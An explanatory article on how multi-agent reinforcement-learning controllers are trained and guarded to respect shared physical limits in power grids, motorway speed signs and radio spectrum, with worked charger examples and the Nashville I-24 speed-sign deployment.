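# Learning controllers that share a physical limit in power grids, road traffic and radio spectrum

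## What a shared physical limit is and why it is hard for separate controllers

Many separate programs adjust equipment at the same time in electricity networks, on motorways and in radio bands. A car charger sets the power it draws from the street's supply, an electronic sign over a motorway sets a speed limit, and a radio transmitter sets its frequency and signal strength. A program that reads measurements and sets equipment is called a controller. Engineers write most controllers as fixed rules. Over the past decade or so, researchers have also built many that learn their rules by trial and reward, and a few of these now control real equipment.

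Some of the limits on this equipment are shared, meaning they apply to the combined effect of several controllers. A transformer, for example, heats up with the total current through it, whichever houses draw that current. A controller that measures only its own equipment cannot check a shared limit. The operator, the organisation or control-room staff accountable for the network, road or band, is responsible for keeping within it.

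### A power line, a road and a radio receiver

The power line that feeds a street has a heating limit and a voltage limit. Current warms the cable and the transformer, and sustained overheating ages their insulation. Current also lowers the voltage along the line, so the last house gets less than the first, while rooftop solar panels raise it. *Reinforcement Learning Meets the Power Grid* (Jin, 2025), a survey of learning methods for electricity networks, gives 0.95 to 1.05 times the nominal voltage as an example of a permitted band, which is 218.5 to 241.5 volts on a 230-volt supply. According to powerquality.blog's *Standard EN 50160* (2021), the European standard EN 50160 defines a dip as a sudden fall below 90% of the declared voltage (207 volts here) that recovers within a minute.

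A road's limit is its capacity. TU Delft's *Chapter 6. Capacity and level of service analysis*, a university course text, defines this as the highest hourly rate at which vehicles can "reasonably be expected" to pass a point under prevailing conditions, usually over 15 minutes. According to the text, a single figure is hard to give, partly because a road carries less once a queue has formed, an effect called the capacity drop. TxDOT's *3.2.8 Validation*, guidance from the Texas road agency, lists 2,400 passenger cars an hour for a freeway lane with a free-flow speed of 70 mph and 2,250 for one at 55 mph. Two lanes of the slower road can take 4,500 cars an hour. If 4,000 an hour are already on the main carriageway, the on-ramps ahead can admit 500 between them, but a signal that counts cars on only one ramp has no data on how many are entering from the others.

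Roads also have rules about how much neighbouring speed signs can differ. The US manual on traffic signs allows a drop of at most 10 mph from one variable speed sign to the next as drivers approach a slowdown. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put learning controllers on the signs of a highway near Nashville. Their paper, *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent … Variable Speed Limit Control System*, explains the rule with an example. Signs that read 70, 60 and 50 comply, but signs that read 70, 50 and 30 do not, even though each number is a legal speed limit by itself.

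US radio law contains a nearly pure example of a shared limit. Small transmitters in the Citizens Broadband Radio Service use some of the same frequencies as satellite earth stations, whose dishes pick up very faint signals. The rule, which FindLaw reproduces, limits the combined emissions of all these transmitters on the same channel within 150 km of an earth station. Their sum at the station may not exceed a median of −129 dBm per megahertz, about a ten-thousandth of a trillionth of a watt. How strongly each transmitter can safely transmit therefore depends on how many others are on the air. If ten transmitters reach the dish equally strongly, each can contribute at most −139 dBm per megahertz, and if a hundred do, the limit for each is −149.

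### The joint constraint

Let eᵢ stand for the effect of controller i on the shared equipment, and C for the most that the equipment can bear. The joint constraint is then

e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ ≤ C

A limit on a single device has the form eᵢ ≤ rᵢ, where rᵢ is the device's rating, and the device's controller can check it using only its own meter. Keeping every device within its rating guarantees the joint limit only if the ratings add up to C or less. Network companies rarely build that much capacity, because customers rarely all use their full rating at once.

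A street with a 100 kW transformer might have houses that draw 40 kW and 20 car chargers rated at 7 kW each. If every charger runs at its rating, the transformer carries 40 + 20 × 7 = 180 kW, which is 80% too much, even though no charger has exceeded any limit that it could check. The houses leave 60 kW for the cars, so the safe share is 3 kW each.

A charger at full power reads 7 kW on its own meter whether or not the transformer is overloaded. Eight cars charging at full power bring the transformer's total load to 96 kW, and a ninth raises it to 103 kW, above the transformer's limit. One charger can also do little by reducing its own power. If it drops to 3 kW while the other nineteen stay at 7 kW, the transformer still carries 176 kW.

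Fixing every charger at 3 kW permanently works only while the houses draw 40 kW or less. If they draw 70 kW, the same share brings the total to 130 kW. A fixed share also wastes capacity when few cars are charging. Five cars would use only 15 kW of the available 60 kW, although all five could charge at the full 7 kW. The right share is the transformer's rating minus the household load, divided by the number of cars, up to the charger's own maximum. A charger measures neither the household load nor the number of cars, so someone has to supply that information or set the share so low that the information hardly matters.

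The arithmetic is easy at a transformer because, ignoring losses, every kilowatt counts the same. For voltage, however, a kilowatt drawn at the far end of the line does more harm than one drawn next to the transformer, and a weak radio transmitter in plain view of the dish can matter more than a strong one behind a hill. The constraint therefore adds up the effects of the controllers' settings rather than the settings themselves. Zhang and colleagues write the speed-sign rule as aᵢ ≤ aᵢ₋₁ + 10, where aᵢ is the speed on one sign and aᵢ₋₁ the speed on the next sign that drivers will reach. This rule is not a sum, but it raises the same difficulty because what one sign may show depends on what another is showing.

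### Controllers that learn

A learning controller acts on a policy, the learned rule that turns its measurements into an action. The usual way to produce one is reinforcement learning, which Donatus, Ter and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems*, describe as a loop. The controller reads the state of its surroundings and the policy selects an action. The surroundings then move to a new state, and the controller receives a number, the reward. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total

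R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and γ a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps further off counts for about a third as much.

A charger's measurements might be the time, the car's battery level and the voltage at the socket. Its action is a power between 0 and 7 kW. If the reward is one point for every kilowatt-hour delivered, training will produce a policy that charges at 7 kW whenever a car needs charging. That policy is good for one car on a quiet street, but it produces the 180 kW when all twenty chargers use it.

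Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several controllers while each one's actions affect the others. An obvious fix for the charger's reward is to subtract points whenever the transformer is overloaded, but that penalty depends mostly on the other nineteen chargers. If only one charger cuts back to 3 kW, it is still penalised because the transformer is at 176 kW, and it has also delivered less energy, so its experience discourages the cut that the street needs. Working out whose action earned the reward is known as the credit assignment problem. Donatus and colleagues list it among the obstacles to real-world use, along with non-stationarity, which arises because the other controllers change their behaviour as they learn. A 7 kW draw that did no harm early in training may therefore cause an overload later.

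### Limits at every instant and limits on average

"At or below C" doesn't specify when the limit applies or how surely it must hold. Jin classifies the safety constraints on learning controllers by both. A cost measures how bad the situation is at each step, such as the kilowatts of overload, and a threshold sets the acceptable amount. The constraint can apply to the accumulated cost or to the cost at each step. It can hold in expectation (on average over everything that might happen) or "almost surely" (with probability 1).

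| | Accumulated cost | Cost at each step |
|---|---|---|
| **On average** | Heating of equipment, battery wear | Voltage levels, car-charging rates |
| **With probability 1** | Stability of the grid over a whole run of events | Grid frequency, reconnecting critical loads after a failure |

The examples in the table are Jin's. Heating is treated most leniently because equipment takes time to warm up, and a brief overload may do no harm if a light load follows it. Frequency is treated most strictly because it changes quickly and even a short departure from the permitted range can be serious. Jin gives 59.8 to 60.2 Hz as an example of that range.

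A limit on the average load is a weak guarantee against overload. Jin points out that, by Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative and averages at most C/k exceeds C with a probability of at most 1/k. To guarantee this way that the street's load exceeds 100 kW no more than 5% of the time, the average load would have to be at most 5 kW, but the houses alone draw 40 kW. An engineer who knew more about the load could do far better, but the average alone does not give a useful guarantee. According to Jin, constraints that must hold with probability 1 may produce more cautious policies and usually take more computation.

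Many limits in force are statistical. CENELEC's *SIST EN 50160* (2023), an edition of the European voltage standard, specifies values within which the voltage "can be expected to remain" under normal operating conditions. The satellite rule caps a median, which by itself doesn't limit how high the upper half of the readings can go. Road capacity "varies stochastically", according to the Transportation Research Board's *Highway Capacity Manual 2010* (2010), so any given location may carry more or less than the national figure. The 10 mph step between signs is not statistical, because two neighbouring signs either comply or they don't. A claim that a group of controllers kept a statistical limit therefore means little without the statistic and the averaging period.

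### Breaches and the stages of deployment

A breach occurs when equipment in the field exceeds a limit or breaks an operating rule. An averted breach is a forbidden action that the policy proposed and fixed code stopped. That code can be an action mask, which removes forbidden actions before the policy chooses, or a safety guard, which corrects the policy's output before it reaches the equipment. Neither term covers an overload in a simulator. If twenty policies on a street each propose 7 kW and a guard reduces each to 3 kW, that is an averted breach. If the guard uses an old reading of the household load and the transformer overloads, that is a breach.

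Nearly every learning controller starts in simulation, where it acts on a software model and its mistakes do no real damage. Some researchers then test controllers on recordings from the real world. *Multi-Agent Spectrum Sharing* (2026) tested policies for radars on recorded radio signals and presents the results as an intermediate step towards live use. A recording cannot show how other radio users would adapt once the radars changed their behaviour.

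In an open-loop test, the controller receives live measurements and computes its actions, but nothing carries them out. Engineers can see whether it copes with late or faulty sensor data and whether it proposes anything forbidden, but not how drivers or other controllers would respond. At the advisory stage, the controller recommends actions and a person decides whether to take them. In closed-loop operation, its actions take effect without prior human approval, and only at this stage must it handle conditions that result from its own unscreened decisions. The Nashville signs went from open-loop testing to closed-loop operation on 8 March 2024.

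Fixed-rule controllers also have field records, often longer than those of learning controllers. These records are evidence that software can stay within a shared limit, but only field results from learning controllers show directly whether a learned policy can.

### How little of the research has left simulation

Such results are scarce. In *A Systematic Review of Distributed Reinforcement Learning for Building-to-District Energy Networks*, Steib, Ohlson Timoudas and Wang (2026) found that 21 of the 22 studies they reviewed used only simulation. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) reports a similar finding for connected devices generally, and cites two earlier surveys that found the same and whose scope includes power grids and traffic control. Zhang and colleagues knew of no learned speed-limit controller before their own that had run on a real highway.

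Reinforcement learning has disappointed longest in traffic lights, where research goes back about two decades. Meess, Gerner and colleagues, who were planning a trial in the German city of Ingolstadt, gave three reasons in *Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control Optimization* (2022) why the methods had not been adopted on real streets. Researchers lacked real data for estimating the changing state of traffic, their policies did not fit the signal controllers that cities own, and nobody could guarantee the necessary resilience. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) still lists simplified signal timings and too little testing under varying traffic among the obstacles. Its controller uses a realistic signal layout and cuts average delay by 11–32% compared with a well-tuned conventional controller, but only in a simulation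 of one intersection.

Figures like that may not hold up in deployment. *Sim2Signal* (2026), a set of tests for traffic-light controllers, argues that results are weak evidence of performance in deployment if nothing changes between training and evaluation. A policy can do well by fitting the quirks of its simulator. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a similar set of tests for electricity networks, warns that a strong score does not guarantee safe operation of a real power system.

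*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) compares a learned policy with a rule-based program, both in simulation and on a real plant. Over 90 simulated days, the learned policy cost less, at 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour against 8.8 for the rule-based program. Over three days on the plant, it cost more, at 8.6 cents against 8.3. Supply security was measured in degrees of temperature, with lower values better. The learned policy scored 0.9 in simulation and 3.5 on the plant, while the rule-based program scored 1.1 in both. The learned policy was also more energy efficient than the program in simulation but less efficient on the plant, even though the simulator was calibrated. The plant trial was short and used a single learned policy, so the result does not test a group of controllers under a shared limit.

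## How a group of controllers is trained to respect a joint limit

Reinforcement learning trains controllers to increase a total reward, so a limit influences them only if engineers build it into the training. Engineers can subtract a penalty from the reward when the controllers exceed the limit, and the size of that penalty can be fixed or change during training. When they train many controllers together, they often evaluate each action using data from the whole network, and often give every controller the same policy.

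### A penalty in the reward

The simplest method subtracts a penalty from the reward for an overload. An engineer chooses the penalty's weight before training, and training updates only the policy.

A policy trained with a penalty for overload may still exceed the limit if doing so earns more than the penalty takes away, so the penalty's weight matters. Suppose each charger on the street with the 100 kW transformer earns one point for every kilowatt-hour it delivers and loses half a point for every kilowatt-hour of overload on the transformer. Delivering one more kilowatt-hour then gains it at least half a point, whatever the other nineteen do. If all twenty charge at 7 kW, the transformer is 80 kW over its rating and each charger scores 7 − 40 = −33 points an hour, whereas each would score 3 if they all charged at 3 kW. Raising the penalty to two points makes it worthwhile to cut back, but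 if a driver has to leave early and the charger earns three points for each remaining kilowatt-hour, it again scores more by adding to the overload.

The shape of the penalty also matters. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced three simulated networks, with 6, 22 and 38 controllers, that later researchers have often used for comparison. Each controller runs a solar inverter, the device that connects solar panels to the grid. An inverter can supply or absorb reactive power, which delivers no usable energy but shifts the voltage. The controllers had to keep the voltage everywhere within 5% of nominal while wasting little power.

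The researchers trained seven learning algorithms with three penalties for voltage deviation. One grew in proportion to the deviation, one grew with its square, and the third was bowl-shaped, rising gently inside the permitted band and steeply outside it. The proportional penalty kept voltages in range most often on the two smaller networks, but wasted the most power on the one with 22 controllers. The squared penalty did worst on those two networks and best on the largest. All three penalties express the same limit, so an engineer can't tell from the limit alone which one to use.

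### A price on the limit

The price method adjusts the weight during training. Its technical names are the Lagrangian or primal-dual method, and the weight, λ, is a Lagrange multiplier. The aim is to maximise the expected total reward J while the expected total cost K stays at or below a threshold d. Training works on the combined quantity

L = J − λ(K − d)

and alternates between two updates. The policy changes so as to raise L, and the price changes according to

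λ ← max(0, λ + η(K̂ − d))

where K̂ is the cost observed in recent runs and η is the step size. The price rises while the cost is above the threshold and falls while it is below. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Decentralized Operation of EV Virtual Power Plant with Limited Network Visibility*, use this rule for charging stations. *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026) likewise replaces a fixed penalty on voltage violations with a multiplier that follows the observed cost.

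In the street example, suppose charging at p kW is worth 7p − p²/2 to a driver, so the first kilowatt is worth the most and power above 7 kW is not worth having. At a price of λ per kilowatt, the charger does best where 7 − p − λ = 0, so it draws 7 − λ kW. The houses leave 60 kW for the cars. The price starts at zero, and each update adds 0.02 times the number of kilowatts by which the cars' total draw exceeds 60 kW.

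| Updates so far | Price λ | Each charger (kW) | All 20 chargers (kW) | Excess over 60 kW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 7 | 140 | 80 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 5.4 | 108 | 48 |
| 2 | 2.56 | 4.44 | 88.8 | 28.8 |
| 3 | 3.14 | 3.86 | 77.3 | 17.3 |

The price approaches 4, at which each charger draws its safe share of 3 kW. Each update raises the price by 0.02 per kilowatt of excess. The 20 chargers together respond by drawing 0.4 kW less for each kilowatt of excess, so 60% of the excess remains. Their total draw gets closer to the 60 kW limit with every update but stays above it, and is still 60.8 kW after nine updates.

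A step of 0.05 would bring demand to exactly 60 kW in one update, but to choose it an engineer must know how many chargers there are and how strongly each responds. Too large a step makes demand swing above and below the limit. Starting with a price of 7 is safer because demand climbs from zero to 24 kW, then 38.4 kW, and approaches 60 kW from below. However, the cars barely charge at first. If the household load later jumps from 40 to 70 kW, only 30 kW is left for the cars, and the chargers will still exceed the limit until the price rises enough to reduce their demand.

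### What the price method achieves in simulation

One task in *PowerZooJax* tests the method on a single controller that schedules 54 generators on a simulated transmission grid. The threshold for overloads is zero.

| Method | Cost per day | Steps with an overloaded line | Steps short of reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, rewarded only for low cost | £1.58 million | 35.5% | 7.3% |
| Fixed rule, cheapest generators first | £2.89 million | 12.4% | 1.0% |
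| Learned, with a price on violations | £3.50 million | 5.9% | 0% |
| Fixed rule, every generator on | £4.34 million | 3.5% | 0% |

Penalizing overloads during training cut them to a sixth but more than doubled the cost. The policy trained without the penalty was cheaper partly because it ignored the lines' ratings, and its overloads became more frequent as training lowered its cost. The penalized policy still exceeded its overload threshold, and leaving every generator on produced fewer overloads. When the researchers lowered the line ratings to 85% of their original values, the penalized policy overloaded a line in 15.6% of steps, compared with 5.0% with every generator on.

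Results for groups of controllers are mixed. In *Safety Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control*, Qu, Ma and Wu (2024) tested a Lagrange multiplier method on the three networks from 2021. From the smallest network to the largest, it kept every voltage in range in about 100%, 100% and 90% of time steps. MADDPG, a penalty-trained method that had done well in the original tests, did so in about 92%, 90% and 75%. The Lagrange multiplier method was clearly better, but on the largest network some voltage would still be out of range for about 2.4 hours a day.

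How well the price works depends on the cost used to set it. Qu and colleagues first counted a cost of 1 whenever any voltage was out of range and 0 otherwise. That worked with 6 controllers but failed with 22 and 38, where the cost gave too little information about how close the group was to success. Adding an intermediate cost for steps in which at least 90% of the network was in range gave the best results overall. They also tried updating the price from a long-run forecast of cost instead of a separate estimate of the current cost. The controllers then kept voltages in range midway through training but later lost the ability, because the forecast underestimated the cost and the price ended up too low.

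Having too few violations can also be a problem. *PowerZooJax* has another task in which twelve controllers run four batteries, four solar inverters and four flexible loads. Voltages almost never left the normal band, even without any control. The researchers then tested the controllers on a narrower band without retraining them. A voltage was out of range in 7.94 of 48 steps with the price-trained group, 4.91 with the penalty-trained group and 8.73 with no control. Doubling the penalty made no difference. In a similar task with one controller, the paper attributes the price method's poor result to sparse violations, which provide little signal for updating the price.

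Huang and colleagues simulated four charging stations with ten chargers each. Their priced method left an average voltage violation of 4.2 thousandths of the nominal voltage, compared with 6.1 to 9.3 for three methods without a price. It also had an extra component for processing recent measurements, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the price. Because a single price covered the sum of voltage violations and unmet charging demand, a policy could meet the threshold by serving drivers better while letting the voltage get worse.

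### Why training happens in simulators

The charger calculation shows that a method can end at a safe setting and still exceed the limit at every step before it gets there. In that example, only the price has to be learned. A real policy also has to learn what its actions do, which means trying some bad ones, so Qu and colleagues add random noise to every action during training.

Training also takes a great deal of experience. The twelve-controller task in *PowerZooJax* uses 10 million half-hour steps, equivalent to about 570 years of operation, which the simulator runs in 79 seconds. Unlike a real network, a simulator can also undo an overload. In the simulator of Wang and colleagues, if the controllers exceed the network's loading capacity, the program returns to the previous state, ends the run and deducts 200 points.

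El Helou, Kalathil and Xie (2020) note in *Fully Decentralized Reinforcement Learning-based Control of Photovoltaics in Distribution Grids* that learning by direct interaction with a live grid may not be feasible. Road researchers also avoid training on the live system. Zhang and colleagues, for example, trained the Nashville speed-sign policy in a traffic simulator before deploying it on the highway.

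Simulation makes the mistakes harmless, but the price then responds only to simulated overloads. In the design of Huang and colleagues, the price is not used once the stations are operating, and each station follows the policy it has learned. If the real network is weaker than the simulated one, the price does not rise to compensate.

### Central training with separate execution

Many of these methods train a second program, called a critic, alongside the policy. The critic estimates how much reward or cost will follow from a situation, and those estimates guide the policy's updates. In central training, the critic receives data from the whole network, while each policy receives only what its controller can measure in operation. After training, the controllers run without the critic.

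On the street, a central critic would receive the household load and the draw of all twenty chargers. This helps with the credit assignment problem, because the critic could learn that cutting one charger from 7 to 3 kW takes 4 kW off the overload, even if the other chargers changed their draw at the same time.

El Helou and colleagues trained solar controllers this way on a simulated 240-node grid based on a real network in the US Midwest. Training pooled their observations so that the controllers could adapt to one another, but in operation they exchanged no messages, even with their neighbours. *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids* (2026) uses the full state of the grid only to calculate rewards in offline training and evaluation. Its controller uses the measurements available to it to decide how much power to curtail.

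In operation, a controller can't use measurements that only the critic had during training. If a charger's own readings are the same on a busy evening as on a quiet one, its policy has to treat the two evenings alike.

The problem gets harder when a controller's actions have effects far away. Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, including researchers from RTE, the French transmission operator, divided simulated transmission grids into zones with a controller for each (*MARL2GRID-TR*, ICLR 2026). Every five minutes the controllers can switch lines on or off and change how equipment is connected inside substations. They are scored on survival, the share of a run during which the grid keeps working.

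On a grid with 14 substations, controllers with a central critic and an ordinary overload penalty survived for 79% of the time in tests on two years of data. A single controller with a view of the entire grid reached 38%, and doing nothing reached 18%. Adding a price cut survival to 19% when the price was on unmet demand and on the grid splitting into islands, and to 4% when it was on line overloads. The priced controllers had still looked promising on their constraints. Costs in this test add up over a run, which ends if the grid collapses, so a grid that fails early has little time to accumulate overloads. A low total cost is therefore poor evidence of safety without the survival figure.

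On a grid with 118 substations, even the method that did best on the small grid failed at switching. Actions that relieved lines in one zone often overloaded distant ones, and the penalty came late and applied to every controller, so it was hard to link it to the action responsible during training. Adjusting the output of generators and batteries was easier, and the group survived for 58% of the time, compared with 29% for doing nothing. A single controller that saw the whole grid reached 67%, but needed about 10 million training steps.

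### One policy for many controllers

Controllers that do the same job can share one policy. Each feeds its own measurements, often with an identification number, into the same learned function, which is trained on data from all of them. Twenty chargers produce twenty sets of examples from one simulated evening, and a newly installed charger can start with a trained policy. Wang and colleagues and Qu and colleagues both share parameters across all their inverters. *PowerZooJax* uses separate policies for batteries, solar inverters and flexible loads because those devices have different actions.

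Sharing a policy works badly when similar devices need to behave differently. For example, a charger at the far end of the street may have to draw less power than one next to the transformer to protect the voltage. A shared policy can learn this only if its inputs indicate where the charger is. Also, if the policy responds wrongly to a situation, every controller in that situation makes the same error at once, and the errors add up on the shared equipment.

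Using one policy across different conditions carries a similar risk. Wang and colleagues compared their learned controllers with droop control, a fixed rule by which an inverter counters the voltage deviation it measures. The learned controllers mostly behaved like the rule and did not clearly outperform it. In a winter test on the largest network, they did the opposite of what was needed, which increased the voltage deviation and the power loss. The researchers suspect that using the same policy in summer and winter caused this.

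### How separately trained batteries over-reacted

Central training requires data from every site, which customers may not want to share. *Distributed Reinforcement Learning Using Local Smart Meter Data for Voltage Regulation* (Liu, Giraldo and colleagues, 2025) tested an alternative in a simulated low-voltage network with three batteries of up to 60 kW each. Each battery's controller trained alone, using data from its own smart meter. A simple electrical model, one voltage source in series with one resistance-like element, stood in for the rest of the network. Training took about a third as long as with a full network model.

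The problem begins in training, where no other battery helps a controller correct the voltage at its node, even though that voltage depends on the neighbours' consumption as well as the node's own. A small action therefore does too little, and training favours a large one. These large actions worked fairly well when the researchers switched on one battery at a time, and each battery reduced the voltage violations at its own node.

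With all three running, each controller still acts as though it were alone. In a simple example with figures that are not from the study, the voltage is 6% above nominal, and one battery charging hard lowers it by 4 percentage points at all three nodes. Alone, the battery brings the voltage to 2% above nominal, which is within a 5% limit. But three batteries that measure the same high voltage all charge hard and together lower it by 12 points, to 6% below nominal. The voltage is then below the lower limit, although every controller did what had worked in training. In the simulation of Liu and colleagues, simultaneous charging likewise pushed the voltage below the lower limit of 95%.

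The researchers tried two corrections. The first multiplies every action by a fixed factor below 1. In the round-figure example, a factor of one third would bring the combined effect back to 4 points. In the second, neighbouring controllers exchange their intended actions and voltage estimates, and each then makes the smallest change that should keep the voltages in range. With three batteries, the exchange worked as long as the factor was above about 0.5, because a smaller one left the batteries too little room to adjust. With six, voltages stayed in range only when the factor was below about 0.4. The paper concludes that more batteries need a larger factor, but its results show the opposite. No single factor worked for both groups, so someone would have to reset it as households bought batteries.

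Separate rewards do not always lead to over-reaction. In *GridLearn*, Pigott, Crozier and colleagues (2021) simulated 192 buildings, 96 of which had learning controllers. Each controller's reward depended only on the voltage at its own building. The researchers warned that a lack of coordination could lead to overcorrection, but instances of excessive voltage fell by 34%. A likely reason is that the controllers learned together in one simulated network, so the voltages they learned from already included the effects of the other buildings' actions.

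### What the methods guarantee

A penalty does not guarantee that the controllers will stay within the limit, even with central training or a shared policy. The price method does include the limit in its equations. In the charger example, one can prove that demand settles at 60 kW for any positive step below 0.1. The proof assumes that there are always twenty chargers, that each draws exactly 7 − λ kW, and that the household load stays constant. On a real street, the number of cars charging and the household load both vary.

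The guarantee is weaker for learned policies. Qu and colleagues, like most users of the method, limit the cost only on average. A threshold of zero would be much stricter, because a cost that is never negative can average zero only if it is almost always zero. *PowerZooJax* set that threshold for the generator task, and the trained policy still overloaded lines in 5.9% of steps. Training may not find a policy that meets the constraint. Even a policy that met the threshold in the simulator would meet it in the field only if the simulator were accurate, and Pigott and colleagues note that utilities may lack accurate models of their networks.

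Some methods outside reinforcement learning do have proofs. El Helou and colleagues describe control schemes that guarantee that voltages converge and remain stable, assuming the network is tree-shaped and loses negligible power in its lines. Local distribution networks usually are tree-shaped, but their lines always lose some power. These schemes also need the electrical properties of each line, which Wang and colleagues say can be very uncertain. Learning methods can borrow this kind of proof. Qu and colleagues cite a 2022 method that guarantees stability by building a suitable mathematical function into the controller, but it applies to a single, centrally run controller. Stability also means only that the voltage settles after a disturbance, so the voltage can still violate its limit before it settles.

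Huang and colleagues list limited safety guarantees, during learning and in deployment, among the unsolved problems of coordinating charging stations. For transmission grids, Marchesini and colleagues recommend supplementing training with filters that check the controllers' actions, and starting in simulation before moving to open-loop tests alongside the operators.

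## How actions are checked before they reach the equipment

Training cannot guarantee that a group of controllers will respect a limit, so engineers put action masks and safety guards between the policy and the equipment. The 67 speed signs near Nashville use both, and researchers have published the rules and counts of how often the guards changed a decision.

### Masks, clipping and projection

An action mask suits a controller that chooses from a short list of options. The policy gives each option a score, and a formula converts the scores into probabilities. The mask gives every forbidden option a large negative score, which makes its probability practically zero. For example, a policy for a speed sign might give 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 mph probabilities of 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 50%. If a rule forbids anything above 50 mph, this policy would break it 70% of the time without a mask. With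 the mask, the probabilities of the three permitted speeds rise to about 17%, 33% and 50%.

Clipping suits a setting on a continuous scale. It replaces a value x with

clip(x) = max(L, min(x, U))

where L and U are the lowest and highest permitted values. A charger rated at 7 kW would turn a request for 9 kW into 7 kW this way. That enforces the charger's own rating but not the transformer's, unless someone keeps updating U.

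Projection can enforce a joint limit directly. A program collects the proposals p₁ to pₙ and looks for the permitted set of actions q₁ to qₙ that is closest to them, usually by minimising

(q₁ − p₁)² + … + (qₙ − pₙ)²

while keeping q₁ + … + qₙ ≤ C and every q at zero or above. Suppose three chargers propose 7, 5 and 2 kW and the transformer has 8 kW to spare. The total has to fall by 6 kW, and the closest permitted set takes 2 kW from each charger, which leaves 5, 3 and 0. The smallest request gets nothing, so the closest set is not necessarily a fair one. Cutting all three in proportion would give 4, 2.9 and 1.1 kW and keep the limit equally well.

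A projection needs every proposed action and the household load in one place. For a voltage limit, it also needs an electrical model of the line, and the result is only as accurate as that model.

Controllers don't need a central program if they decide in turn. Each one receives the choices made so far, and its mask or clip allows only what is left. On the street with 60 kW for twenty cars, the first eight chargers could take 7 kW each and the ninth 4 kW, and the other eleven would get nothing. The limit holds, but a car's place in the order determines whether it charges. The Nashville signs also decide in turn, but they don't draw on a shared total, because the main rule compares each sign only with the next one.

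### Training the Nashville signs

The signs hang from gantries about half a mile apart on 17 miles of Interstate 24. There are 34 for westbound traffic and 33 for eastbound. Every 30 seconds, day and night, each controller chooses a speed of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph.

Zhang and colleagues trained eight controllers in a traffic simulator on a seven-mile model of the westbound road. The eight signs stood upstream of the point where a busy two-lane ramp joins the highway. In the first simulated hour, 1,850 vehicles per lane entered the main road, enough to cause a queue. In the second hour, the flow fell by half. The researchers assumed that only 5% of drivers would obey the signs, although an obedient driver also holds back the cars behind. They chose the number of controllers by trial and error, to balance good training against manageable computation.

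All eight signs shared one policy with five inputs. Two are the traffic speed near the sign and the occupancy, which is the share of time that vehicles cover the detector. Two more are the same measurements at the next sign upstream. The fifth is the speed chosen for the next sign downstream, further along the road. None of these inputs depends on the number of signs, so the researchers could copy the policy to 34 signs in a larger simulation and then to the 67 real ones.

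The reward had three parts. The first penalised high speed limits in congestion, the second encouraged limits on neighbouring signs that slowed drivers smoothly before a queue, and the third encouraged high limits in light traffic. The second also steered the policy towards steps of at most 10 mph between signs, but the researchers expected the policy to break that rule sometimes and did not rely on the reward to enforce it.

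Real traffic differed from the simulation. In *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared samples from ten simulated runs with samples from ten westbound rush hours. The real observations were further from the simulated ones than from each other. Real sensor data also arrived every 30 seconds, rather than every minute as in the simulator. They treat the low intervention rate as evidence that the policy copes with the mismatch. That evidence is limited, because the guards check only whether a speed is permissible, not whether another would have served traffic better.

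Before the launch, the policy ran in an open-loop test from 1 January to 8 March 2024. The researchers used such tests to adjust the mask and guards until they were satisfied with the policy's behaviour. Every new version of the software still runs on live data at Vanderbilt University for about a month, then must pass a checklist of tests with the state's traffic software. By December 2024 the team had put 16 releases through this process, and some of those releases refined the speed-limit algorithm.

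### One decision, from sensor to sign

In each round, a program first fills gaps in the sensor data by interpolation and picks the relevant sensor for each sign. It then works through the signs in one direction of travel, starting with the one that drivers reach last. That sign has no neighbour downstream, so the program assumes one that shows the default maximum.

Suppose the next sign downstream will show 40 mph and traffic near our sign is moving at 43 mph. The mask enforces the 10 mph rule, aᵢ ≤ aᵢ₋₁ + 10, which leaves 30, 40 and 50 mph as options for our sign. The US rule restricts only the steps by which signs slow drivers down, so the mask allows any increase from one sign to the next, such as from 30 to 70 mph.

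Suppose the policy picks 30. The mask permits this, but 30 is well below the actual traffic speed. Tennessee's traffic managers require the signs to stay close to actual speeds, so that motorists can understand them. The first safety guard, called speed matching, therefore corrects the two extreme choices:

- If the policy picks 30, then V = clip(min(aᵢ₋₁ + 10, f(v))).
- If the policy picks 70 and occupancy is at or above a threshold, then V = clip(f(v)).
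- Otherwise, V = aᵢ.

Here v is the measured speed, f(v) is the next multiple of 10 above it, and the clip keeps the result between 30 and 70. In the example, f(43) and aᵢ₋₁ + 10 are both 50, so the guard changes 30 to 50. The program passes this corrected value to the next sign upstream, whose mask then allows values up to 60. Speed matching does not change the middle choices, so a choice of 40 would remain 40 even if traffic were moving at 65.

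After all the signs have a speed, the program goes through them again with the second guard:

V′ = min(V, V_max)

V_max is the highest speed allowed on that part of the road. It is 70 mph at most signs and 65 or 55 at others, and operators can lower it for events such as roadworks. Our sign has a maximum of 70 mph, so it stays at 50 mph.

The third guard removes what the researchers call a bounce, in which a single sign shows a higher speed than both of its neighbours. Drivers who pass 30, 60 and 50 in that order would speed up for half a mile and then slow down again. The guard sets the middle sign to

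V″ = max(V′ᵢ₊₁, V′ᵢ₋₁)

which turns the sequence into 30, 50, 50. The 2024 paper gives the formula with min in place of max, which would produce 30, 30, 50. Either version removes the bounce, but the earlier one asks for a much lower speed. In our example the sign upstream shows 60 and the one downstream 40, so there is no bounce and the 50 stands.

The result then goes to SmartWay CS, the software that Tennessee's traffic management centre uses to run its roads. SmartWay CS checks the speeds against the constraints again before posting them. A separate check like this can catch a programming error in the guards if it has its own correct copy of the rules. Zhang and colleagues do not describe what SmartWay CS does with a speed that fails.

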